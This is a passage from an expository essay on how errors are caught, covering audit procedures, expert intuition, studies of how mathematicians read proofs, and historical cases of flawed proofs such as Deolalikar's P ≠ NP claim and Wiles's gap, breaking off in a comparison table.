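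Levitt's doubt was a top-level check, and it was correct. The scan was a stepwise check of whether the pills matched the order. They did, because the mistake was in the order, where somebody had typed a wrong number into one field. The scan could reveal the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it couldn't show whether 39 pills was a sensible dose. Levitt seems to have treated it as evidence that the dose was right, much as good estimators accepted a faulty calculator's answers.

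The hospital's computer system also had a top-level check. The Hospitalist reports that its safety features flagged the excessive dose each time, but the order still went through. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), which outlines Wachter's account, notes that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore alerts because they are so common. Most of those alerts are presumably about doses that are slightly high or unusual for good reason, and if a 39-fold overdose produces the same kind of warning, that warning is easy to dismiss too.

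Levitt needed a way to confirm the dose without relying on the order, and either the head nurse or a printed dosing guide would have been enough. This single case can't show how often a nurse's doubts are right.

### How auditors check totals and details

An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they are free of *material* errors, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors compare totals and ratios with what they expect (*analytical procedures*) and examine individual transactions and balances (*tests of details*). Analytical procedures have roughly the same role in an audit as overview checking has in structural design.

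Suppose a company owed its bank 2 million dollars all year at 5% interest. An auditor would expect 100,000 dollars of interest in the accounts. If the accounts show 75,000, the bookkeeper may have left out the last quarter's payment. An auditor who checks the three recorded payments against the bank statements will find them all correct. To find the missing payment through a test of details, the auditor would have to start from the loan agreement and look for payments that should be in the accounts.

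Suppose a manager charges a $3,000 private holiday to a travel budget of $400,000. The charge changes the total by less than 1%, so an auditor would not detect it by comparing the total with last year's and would have to look at the receipt.

In *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, Hylas and Ashton (1982) examined errors that auditors had found in real accounts and recorded what first signalled each one. Analytical procedures and discussions with the client accounted for a large share. Common causes of the errors included inexperienced staff and recording income or costs in the wrong period. In a later count of 368 proposed corrections from 186 audits by one large firm, about half of the errors first came to light through analytical procedures, questions to the client, or expectations based on the previous year's errors.

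Messier (1982), in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, found this encouraging because analytical procedures appeared to be as effective as tests of details and were probably cheaper. But he was puzzled that they had signalled small errors as well as large ones, since a comparison of totals should mostly reveal large ones. The small errors may still have been material. He added that the auditors may have known from earlier audits where a company's controls were weak. If so, that knowledge partly explains how they detected the errors.

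### Errors that the counts leave out

A more basic problem with these counts is that the studies mainly use errors that auditors detected and assume that undetected errors are similar, as Caster, Massey and Wright point out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*. The share of errors that a procedure signalled first also depends on when auditors used that procedure.

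Suppose a set of accounts contains 100 errors. Analytical procedures can detect 40% of them and tests of details can detect 70%, and an error missed by one method is no harder to find with the other. The table shows what auditors would record in their files.

| Order of work | First signalled by analytical procedures | First signalled by tests of details | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical procedures first | 40 | 42 | 18 |
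| Tests of details first | 12 | 70 | 18 |

Auditors often use analytical procedures early, to plan the rest of the audit. If they do so in this example, the two methods would look about equally good in the files, although one can find 70 of the errors and the other only 40. The 18 errors that neither method finds would not be in the files. Deliberate fraud is especially likely to be missing. Only 4% of the errors in Hylas and Ashton's research appeared to be intentional, and Messier warned against relying on that figure because the usual procedures may not detect deliberate manipulation.

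Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, avoided the problem by using computer simulations, so they knew about every error and could count both misses and false alarms. Noisier data made the procedures less effective. The results apply to real audits only as far as the simulated accounts and errors resemble real ones.

Whether an overall check catches an error depends largely on how precise the auditor's expectation is. Suppose a chain of ten similar shops reports sales of 50 million dollars, and one shop has overstated its sales by 2 million. If the auditor can predict only total sales to within 10%, the error is too small to notice. But if the auditor can predict each shop's sales of about 5 million to within 10%, an extra 2 million in one shop stands out. According to *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, an official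 panel reported in 2000 that analytical procedures were too weak in 20% of the cases where auditors used them as their main test of an area.

Tests of details can also fail completely if the documents are false, because checking the accounts against a forged document only shows that the two agree. The same paper mentions the frauds at Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, and ZZZZ Best, an American carpet-cleaning company. In both cases the auditors apparently accepted forged faxes or photocopies instead of insisting on originals.

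### When to trust an impression

Psychologists have disagreed about whether experts' intuitions deserve trust. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

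- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Experts may meet both conditions without knowing what the cues are. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. They had turned an unexplained impression into cues that other people could learn and test, much as a mathematician may turn a vague doubt about a proof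 into a counterexample.

Experience without good feedback can make people's judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Confidence cannot replace either condition. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed the assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. So when someone says an answer looks wrong, it is more useful to ask how many similar answers they have judged, and how they found out which were wrong, than to ask how sure they are.

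Mammograms seem to meet the first condition, since they contain a signal that radiologists can detect at a glance. Feedback is harder to get. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for years, if at all, and never finds out whether the first half-second alone would have given the right answer. Better feedback might help. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people with no medical training nine sessions in which the only feedback was each image's category. Afterwards, 12 of them were better at recognising every kind of abnormal mammogram, including those without a visible tumour.

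A general practitioner gets even less practice with the cases that matter most. At the rate in the Belgian research, a doctor who judged 1,000 children not to be seriously ill would be wrong about two of them. This lack of practice may be why the feelings of doctors in training were less useful.

Kahneman and Klein say that auditors, like doctors and nurses, have *fractionated expertise*, meaning they are skilled at some parts of the job and not at others. Auditors may do well with hard data, such as the amounts customers owe, and much less well with signs of fraud. The two conditions help explain the difference. Bookkeepers make the same kinds of mistake year after year, and an auditor who suspects one can check the invoices and find out within days. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997), in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, argue that auditors also need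 to know the categories of error before they can learn from experience how common each one is.

Fraud is rarer, and the people who commit it try to make the accounts look normal, so the cues are less reliable. Feedback is also poor, because auditors who accept fraudulent accounts have no reason to think they were wrong unless someone discovers the fraud.

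## How mathematicians read proofs

Many mathematicians say that they skim a proof for its overall structure before reading it line by line, which is also how Tao suggests looking for global errors. Researchers have tested this by asking mathematicians to think aloud and by recording their eye movements. The results only partly match what mathematicians say they do.

### Thinking aloud

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight mathematicians at an American university up to eight short arguments about whole numbers. He presented four as students' work and four as papers that a colleague might submit to a journal. The mathematicians thought aloud while deciding whether each argument was a valid proof.

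Seven of the eight mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they were reading and whether its assumptions were allowed. One student argument was supposed to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Its second line sets n equal to 3m, which assumes the conclusion. One mathematician rejected the proof as soon as he read this line, and all eight judged it invalid. Another argument began by assuming that n² is odd, so one mathematician looked ahead to check whether the student also covered the even case.

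Mathematicians can test a proof's structure without skimming the whole proof. The opening lines usually show what the author is assuming, and a glance down the page shows whether a case is missing.

The mathematicians then went through the proofs line by line. Weber counted 225 occasions when one of them read a claim that could be right or wrong. They accepted 122 of the claims immediately and without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the other 77 cases they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the claim. Only 15 of these reasons amounted to a proof. Another 33 were informal arguments, 19 were examples, and 10 fitted no category.

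One claim was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. A mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but one example is weak evidence. In another argument, the claim was that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. That holds for 5, 13 and 17 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All eight mathematicians rejected this argument, but a reader who stopped after trying 5 would have accepted the false claim.

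As mathematicians check a proof step by step, they make many small sanity checks. They often test whether a line could be true, without working out whether it follows from the lines above.

### What mathematicians say they do

In Weber and Mejia-Ramos's *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), nine successful researchers described how they read published proofs. All nine said that examples make them more confident that a proof is correct. One said that without examples he can "go off-track or believe some things that are not true".

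Several mathematicians also described dividing a proof into large sections, asking what each is meant to achieve, and seeing whether together they give the theorem. Weber and Mejia-Ramos quote a similar account by the mathematician William Thurston, who would look over several paragraphs, recognise the idea the author was carrying out, and often feel that he could write out the details more easily than read them.

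Two of the nine said they assume a published proof is correct. Another said he would feel unable to use a theorem if he couldn't follow its proof, even if somebody he respected immensely believed it.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos suspect that mathematicians judge the main methods of a proof better than its details. They cite estimates that half of all published proofs contain a logical error, although most published theorems are true. We would expect this if referees checked the methods well and the details badly. But the estimates are rough, and most theorems could be true even if referees judged methods badly too, because mathematicians are often convinced that a theorem is true before they try to prove it.

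How much mathematicians rely on overall judgment probably also depends on the subject. One mathematician told Weber that in his own field he has "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and a good sense of whether an argument will work. In number theory, he said, he does not trust his intuition and has to check every step. None of Weber's eight participants specialised in number theory, so he may have watched them in a subject where they rely on overall judgment less than usual.

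### Six proofs and an eye tracker

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short proofs to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Five of the proofs had also appeared in Weber's experiment. Participants took as long as they liked to judge each proof valid or invalid, while cameras hidden in the screen recorded where they looked.

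| Proof | Main difficulty | Mathematicians who rejected it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses n for two different numbers | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 2 | Awkwardly written | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| 3 | Gives no reason for the key step | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| 4 | Assumes the conclusion | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| 5 | Leaves definitions and assumptions unstated | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
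| 6 | Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The students rejected them 26 times out of 54, about the rate expected from guessing.

All six theorems are true, so the mathematicians could reject a proof only by finding fault with its reasoning, not by testing its conclusion. Proof 6, for example, is supposed to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which is true.

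They disagreed about the other three proofs, but not necessarily because some of them missed an error. Proof 3 goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step works because 3 is prime, which the proof doesn't mention. With 4 in place of 3, the same argument would show that 2 is a multiple of 4, because 2 × 2 is. All eight mathematicians in Weber's experiment knew the theorem that fills this gap, but five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student's class had already proved.

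The mathematicians at Loughborough split six to six on Proof 5, which derives the integral of 1/x from the formula for other powers of x. One of them said "I bet it works" but complained that she couldn't tell which definitions the author was using. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement when they asked 109 mathematicians about a proof in undergraduate calculus. Mathematicians seem to agree more when the methods are familiar. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreement about an argument that used a picture and one that used a computer.

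These differences make false alarms hard to count. Most mathematicians in both experiments accepted Proof 2, and its algebra is correct. Six of the 20 rejected it, but at least two of those six objected to how it was written. Whether those objections count as false alarms depends on whether the mathematicians were supposed to judge the writing.

### Looking for the skim

If people skim a proof before reading it carefully, their eyes should reach the last line early. The mathematicians at Loughborough first looked at the last line after an average of 50% of their reading time, and the students after 66%. The figures were almost the same for Proof 2, a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an overview might have been useful. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so.

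The mathematicians differed from the students mainly in how they read the lines. They moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. They also spent a larger share of their time on words and a smaller share on formulas. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working harder to find the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

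To test this, they counted how often readers of Proof 6 looked back at the previous line and then returned. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times at steps that needed a reason than at steps that didn't, and the students five more times. But six of the eight steps needed a reason, so readers who looked back more often at every step would also show a larger difference.

Inglis and Alcock point out that the proofs in their study were short and at undergraduate level. A mathematician might take in a nine-line proof as a single idea, with no larger structure to look for, but might read a research paper differently.

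Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) replied that the averages hid the skimming. A reader who reached the last line after 10% of the reading time on three proofs and after 90% on the other three would average 50%. They analysed each reading separately and concluded that mathematicians often skimmed. By their count, half of the mathematicians first read through Proof 5 within 30% of their total reading time on it.

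In their response, *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock argued that an early look at the last line doesn't show that someone has read the lines in between. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line of Proof 5 after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return until 51%. A blink or head movement can cause such an early glance. In their plots of all the eye movements for Proof 5, the fastest first read-through took about 30% of the reader's time, which is slow for a skim. Their objection seems right, since one glance at a line is very little evidence of how someone read the rest.

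### Reading research papers

Inglis and Alcock then repeated the test with research papers in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018). Ten mathematicians each chose a paper of 4 to 53 pages that they had been planning to read. They read it on a screen for 17 to 65 minutes, as if preparing to write a short summary for other mathematicians. The researchers counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time.

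None of the ten readers skimmed. Five read the paper more or less straight through, and three did the same and then reread particular sections. One got stuck on the introduction, and another spent much of the session making notes. Inglis and Alcock also looked at how each person read the first self-contained argument in the paper, and again found no skimming.

They compared this with an earlier survey in which 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. People can agree with that statement without skimming every time. If 92% of readings began with a skim, the chance of seeing no skims in ten readings would be about one in 100 billion. If the same 92% of mathematicians skimmed a third of the proofs they read, the chance would be about one in 40, so seeing none would still be evidence against frequent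 skimming, but much weaker evidence.

The set-up may also have discouraged skimming, because readers had to go through the pages one at a time and could not jump to the end. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may use "skim" to mean a slower kind of reading. Someone who spends weeks on a difficult paper might call an hour with it a skim.

### What referees check

None of these experiments recorded anyone refereeing a real paper, and referees may read differently. Greiffenhagen distinguishes referees, who read a paper to appraise it, from researchers who look through it for passages that could help their own work. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians, and all of them said they read published proofs for useful ideas.

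One of the nine said of refereeing, "I simply don't always have time to look over all the details". He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author needs to show, then finds the main idea and sees whether it will work. If it does, he expects the details will probably work too.

This way of refereeing should catch a theorem that conflicts with known results, or a method that is too weak. But it could easily miss the mistake in Proof 6. The main idea there is to multiply all the known primes of a certain kind, add a small number, and show that the result must have a new prime factor of the same kind. A very similar argument works for primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The theorem is true and the method is standard, so a referee who checked only those would have little reason to doubt the proof. Finding the mistake requires testing the one line that contains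 it.

How closely mathematicians check a proof also depends on who wrote it. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. One said he usually assumes that something strange in a student's proof is nonsense, but in a mathematician's proof he tries to work out what the author means. That can be reasonable, since students hand in more bad proofs, but it also means that readers may assume a respected author's mistake makes sense.

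Readers in turn rely on referees. In Mejía-Ramos and Weber's survey, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), 72% of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. Dreher and Heinze point out in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs* (2018) that more than half of these mathematicians had never refereed a paper. If a referee trusts the author on the details, many readers can end up believing a proof whose details only the author has checked.

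Dreher and Heinze asked 243 mathematicians, most of them experienced referees, what would lead them to accept a theorem in their own work. They agreed most strongly that they would accept it after verifying the proof step by step. On average, they agreed moderately that they would accept it after partly checking the proof, if they knew that many others had checked it, or if they found it in a refereed journal. A minority rejected everything except step-by-step checking. Dreher and Heinze cite earlier research by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove that also found mathematicians who insist on checking the proof of every result they use.

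The survey does not show how often respondents check proofs step by step. Someone who checks one proof in fifty this way could still strongly agree that checking is a good reason to accept a theorem. Full professors relied on journals less than junior researchers did, perhaps because professors know more about refereeing. Respondents who had never refereed also trusted journals more than experienced referees did, but only seven respondents had never refereed.

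### Whether the impressions are right

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by examples or by the word of an authority, and sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read. An overall judgment of the result could be one reason for such doubts, but the methods in these studies are not well suited to detecting such judgments.

Thinking aloud reveals only what people put into words. The mathematicians in Weber's experiment accepted 122 claims without comment. They may have checked the logic too quickly to mention it, or the claims may have looked right. Having to talk may also change how people think.

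The eye-tracking results are evidence against mathematicians skimming a proof for its structure first, but they provide little evidence about whether mathematicians judge the plausibility of the theorem. Eye tracking shows where people look but not why, and a reader can decide that a theorem looks wrong from its statement, which is printed above the proof, before reading the proof.

Interviews and surveys can show that mathematicians believe their impressions are useful, but not how often those impressions are right. People can also be wrong about how they work, like the mathematician who wrongly thought she had scanned the proofs.

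A better test would be closer to the mammogram experiments. Researchers could give mathematicians a minute with a theorem in their own field and an outline of its proof, ask how likely the result is to hold up, and compare the answers with what careful checking had already established. The material would have to include false theorems as well as bad proofs of true ones. Weber's experiment and Inglis and Alcock's six-proof experiment used only true theorems, so they could not test whether mathematicians can sense that a result is false.

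## How errors in famous proofs were found

Nobody has yet run an experiment with false theorems, so the best evidence on experts' overall judgment is the record of real proofs that turned out to contain errors. Some of these errors were found when a critic noticed that the argument would also prove something false, and others only when a reader went through the details of a result nobody had doubted.

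### A week with Deolalikar's proof

In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 102-page draft proof that P ≠ NP. Computer scientists and mathematicians examined it in public, mostly in the comments on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, so there is a dated record of who objected to what.

Deolalikar's proof concerned *satisfiability*, or SAT, the general form of the guest-list problems 2SAT and 3SAT. In k-SAT, each condition gives the host up to k options. A fast method exists for 2SAT, but Deolalikar claimed that none exists for 9SAT. Because a proposed guest list is easy to check, his claim, if true, would mean that P ≠ NP.

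Deolalikar's argument was about the set of all solutions. When there are enough random conditions, the guest lists that satisfy them form an enormous number of clusters, and lists from different clusters differ in a large share of the guests. He argued that describing such a set takes more parameters than a fast method can handle.

Lipton and Regan (2010), in *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP*, listed the main objections to a claimed proof about a day after it became public. Three were doubts about the logic. The fourth came from Cristopher Moore, who studies the clusters of solutions that the proof relied on. He soon added that a much easier problem has such clusters too.

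In this easier problem, XORSAT, each condition requires the number of guests from a certain group to be odd or even. Suppose an odd number of Alice, Bob and Carol must come, and an even number of Bob, Carol and Dave. Adding the two conditions cancels out Bob and Carol, so exactly one of Alice and Dave must come. Combining conditions this way removes one guest at a time. With 1,000 guests and 1,000 conditions, it takes at most about a billion simple operations, which a computer can do in seconds. XORSAT has clusters too, so clusters alone don't make a problem hard.

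In *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (Lipton, 2010), Deolalikar replied that 2SAT never forms the clusters, and that XORSAT does not count because its solutions have a short description. A commenter pointed out that the XORSAT argument was circular. We know that XORSAT's solutions have a short description because somebody found one, and k-SAT's might have one that nobody has found yet. The author in Luca's story made the same mistake with 2SAT.

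Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, first objected that SAT seems to stay hard even when there is only one solution, so a hard problem can have a very simple set of solutions. A commenter answered that Deolalikar only needed problems with complicated solution sets to be hard, and did not need those with simple sets to be easy. *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) outlines a construction by Williams that challenges the claim about complicated sets. It starts with any set of conditions and one guest list that satisfies them. For every guest on that list, it swaps "invite" and "leave out" wherever they occur in the conditions.

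Suppose the conditions are "invite Alice or invite Bob" and "leave out Alice or leave out Bob". The solutions are to invite only Alice or only Bob. If we swap "invite" and "leave out" for Alice, the conditions become "leave out Alice or invite Bob" and "invite Alice or leave out Bob". The first solution becomes inviting nobody, and the second becomes inviting both. There are still two solutions, and they still differ in both guests.

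The swap always preserves the differences between solutions, so it preserves the clusters. But inviting nobody now meets every condition, and a method that tries the empty list first will succeed at once. Anyone who judged difficulty only by the shape of the set would have to call this new problem as hard as the old one. (The swap doesn't help to solve SAT, because making it requires a solution.)

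### The error in the logic

These objections suggested that the proof was wrong but did not show where, as Williams acknowledged of his own. *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (Lipton, 2010), published on 12 August, included a letter from the logician Neil Immerman that pointed to a place where the proof failed.

Deolalikar had relied on Immerman's theorem that P consists of exactly the problems expressible in a certain logical language. In this language, one can apply a definition repeatedly until it adds nothing new. For example, to define the set of towns you can reach by road, you start with your own and repeatedly add every town with a road to one already in the set, until the set stops growing.

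Deolalikar considered only definitions that build up a set of single items, like the towns, and assumed that no stage depends on the order of the items. Immerman explained that both restrictions matter. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a queue and each knows only who is next. A definition of "comes before" can start with pairs made of each person and the next, then join these pairs to cover people up to two places apart, then four, and so on, until ten doublings cover the whole queue. This definition builds up pairs, and every stage depends on the order. With Deolalikar's restrictions, the language cannot express every problem in P, so even if the rest of his proof were right, he would have shown only that SAT lies outside some smaller class.

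Two other specialists, Steven Lindell and Albert Atserias, had independently found much the same problem. A commenter who had raised one of Immerman's points a day earlier added that the restricted language can express 2SAT, but not XORSAT or even whether the number of items is odd. This helped to explain the global objection, because if Deolalikar had ruled out only methods that cannot tell odd from even, his argument would make XORSAT seem hard.

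### One term in two senses

After these criticisms, Deolalikar said he would drop part of the logic. The critics then looked more closely at the top level of the argument, where he compared numbers of parameters. On 14 August, Tao found what he considered the fundamental problem. Deolalikar had never defined precisely what it means to describe a set with few parameters, and he used the idea in two senses.

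Suppose a host wants to choose a random guest list from 30 people, with an even number of guests. He can toss a coin for each of the first 29 people, but whether he invites the last one depends on all the earlier choices. A table covering every combination of those choices has 2²⁹ rows, about 537 million. If he keeps a running note of whether the number of guests so far is odd or even, each new note depends only on the previous note and whether he invites the next person, so each step needs a table with only four rows. The set of even-sized guest lists therefore has a short description if he may use extra variables, such as the notes, but not if he may use only the variables for who is invited.

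A fast method can use extra variables for its intermediate results, so the sets it produces are sure to have short descriptions only if those descriptions can use such variables too. Deolalikar had at most given reasons to think that SAT has no short description without them. Both claims can be true, so they don't settle whether P equals NP. A commenter on Lipton and Regan's post said that Deolalikar had proved only that the two senses differ, which takes half a page. The error is like the one with "bounded" functions.

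The two kinds of search helped each other. The XORSAT objection meant that Deolalikar needed some property that SAT has and XORSAT lacks, so readers kept asking what he meant by the number of parameters. The errors in the logic led him to drop part of his method, which left the parameters as the obvious place to look. Once Tao had separated the two senses of "number of parameters", critics could say exactly what was missing. XORSAT has a short description when extra variables are allowed, so Deolalikar needed to prove that SAT does not.

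Commenters found a simple way around the faulty logic in Deolalikar's attempted proof that P ≠ NP, but they could not complete the last step, which would have proved the result. Deolalikar promised to submit a corrected version for journal review, but the problem is still open.

Aaronson had made up his mind before anyone found these errors. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, he defended his offer to pay Deolalikar $200,000 if the proof held up. He had spent a sleepless night with the manuscript but had not pinpointed a flaw. Winning such a bet is weak evidence of his judgment of this particular paper, since anyone who bet against every claimed proof of P ≠ NP would have won every time so far. More impressively, Aaronson had guessed that the mistake was in how Deolalikar used the logical description of P, because he remembered an earlier failed proof whose author was confused about the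 order of the items. But this was only one guess, and he reported it after Immerman's letter.

### Two claims about graph isomorphism

A 2008 preprint by Shmuel Friedland on graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks are the same) prompted Aaronson's ten warning signs. Three people had told Aaronson that the paper looked good, but Friedland soon withdrew it. According to one of Aaronson's commenters, László Babai of the University of Chicago was the first to find the flaw, having set everything else aside to study the paper.

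The claim was plausible, but the method, if it worked, would also imply P = NP. A related problem, finding a copy of one network inside a larger one, is as hard as any problem in NP, while strong evidence suggests that graph isomorphism is not. A fast method for graph isomorphism therefore has to rely on a property that the harder problem lacks.

In November 2015, Babai announced a method of his own for the same problem. Its running time was *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. This was much better than the previous record, and researchers hailed it as the theoretical advance of the decade, according to Quanta Magazine's *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished — Again* (2017).

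Harald Helfgott, a number theorist at the University of Göttingen, found an error in Babai's proof nearly 14 months later. He was preparing a seminar talk on the proof, and Lipton and Regan (2017) note in *Babai's Result* that he spent months studying it in full detail. Babai's method worked, but he had miscalculated its running time. On 4 January 2017 Babai withdrew the quasipolynomial claim and replaced it with a slower running time, which the blog Computational Complexity (2017) still considered a huge breakthrough. Five days later he announced a revised method that restored the original claim, and Helfgott confirmed the repair the same week.

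An overall check probably could not have found this error. The claimed running time and the slower one were both better than any earlier result, and neither conflicted with a known limit. The method would not have looked suspicious either, because its main ideas were sound. To find the error, somebody had to check the calculation of the running time.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 23 June 1993. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer checking his part of the manuscript line by line and emailing Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered most of the questions easily, but by September he realised that one of them had exposed a gap. He had no guarantee that the method he used for a crucial estimate worked as he had assumed.

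Testing the conclusion would not have revealed the gap, since Fermat's theorem is true and most mathematicians already believed it. Wiles's overall plan was also sound, and he kept to it in the final proof. He wanted to prove enough of a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, for the theorem to follow.

The error affected only one step, but Wiles spent about a year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and nearly gave up. On 19 September 1994 he saw that the reason the method failed allowed him to rescue a different approach, which he had abandoned years earlier. The journal published the corrected proof in 1995.

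### A theorem and its counterexample

In a 2014 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described a case in which an objection to a theorem as a whole was correct, but nobody could find the error in the proof. In 1991, he and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem saying that certain algebraic structures capture everything about the shape of a space that bending and stretching don't change. In 1998, Carlos Simpson released a preprint arguing that the theorem had a counterexample.

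Simpson could not say where the published proof went wrong. One of the two arguments had to contain a mistake, and Voevodsky and Kapranov, who both had strong reputations, thought it was Simpson's. Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody pushed to resolve the disagreement. Voevodsky did not find the mistake in his and Kapranov's proof until 2013, 15 years after Simpson's preprint, and they could not repair the theorem because it was false.

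A correct counterexample refutes a theorem, so in principle Simpson had settled the question in 1998. But his counterexample relied on a long technical argument that only specialists could check. When both sides offer long arguments, an objection to the result as a whole may not convince the author until somebody also finds the specific error in the proof.

Voevodsky also described a mistake in one of his papers from 1993. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used its results without noticing the mistake. He discovered it around 2000 while giving a lecture course, when Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. A key lemma was false, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published the correction in 2006. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles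 arguments they know to be correct.

### Wrong proofs of true theorems

The theorems that Wiles and Babai set out to prove turned out to be true, which seems to be common when a proof is flawed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, by the writer Gwern, collects many accounts of mathematical mistakes. Gwern found far more flawed proofs of true theorems than of false ones. For example, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she fixed every error without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper.

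A structural test of an argument can sometimes find an error that no check of the conclusion can, because the conclusion is true. In 1693, Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which is most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly chose the first (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%). He gave a correct calculation and a separate argument that was wrong. Gwern reports that readers overlooked the mistake for more than 250 years.

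Newton divided the dice into groups of six. He argued that the first player needs a six in one group, while the second has the harder task of getting one in each of two groups. This ignores the possibility that both sixes come from the same group. His answer is right, so checking it can't reveal the mistake. But he never used the fact that a six comes up one time in six, so his argument should work equally well for heads with coins. The chance of at least one head with six coins is 98.4%, and the chance of at least two with twelve coins is 99.7%, so the second player does better. Since the argument gives a false result for coins, it can't be valid for dice.

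In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map too, so it refuted the proof but not the theorem. Kempe's argument still showed that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

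A single example can refute many proofs at once. The *Jacobian conjecture*, from 1939, is about maps made of polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map enlarges or shrinks small regions. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so it never sends two points to the same place. Gwern quotes an account in which Anatoli Vitushkin refuted every proof known in the 1960s with one map. His map was not made of polynomials, so it did not disprove the conjecture, but the proofs would have applied to it too.

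Simple maps show why a proof of the Jacobian conjecture has to use the assumption that the map is polynomial. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere, but it isn't one-to-one over the complex numbers, because x and x + 2πi give the same result.

In July 2026, the conjecture itself turned out to be false. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Fortune (2026) reports that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but that it sends three different points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with proof-verification software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Anyone who knew this map could have rejected any general proof of the conjecture without reading it, but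 the map took 87 years to find. The case of two variables remains open.

### Whether the kind of objection predicts the outcome

The table compares six of these cases. The times run from the public announcement or publication to the objection.

| Claim | Objection | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deolalikar, P ≠ NP | Moore and Williams: would make easy problems hard | Days | Not repaired |
| Friedland, graph isomorphism | Flaw, apparently found first by Babai; the method would also imply P = NP | Days | Withdrawn |
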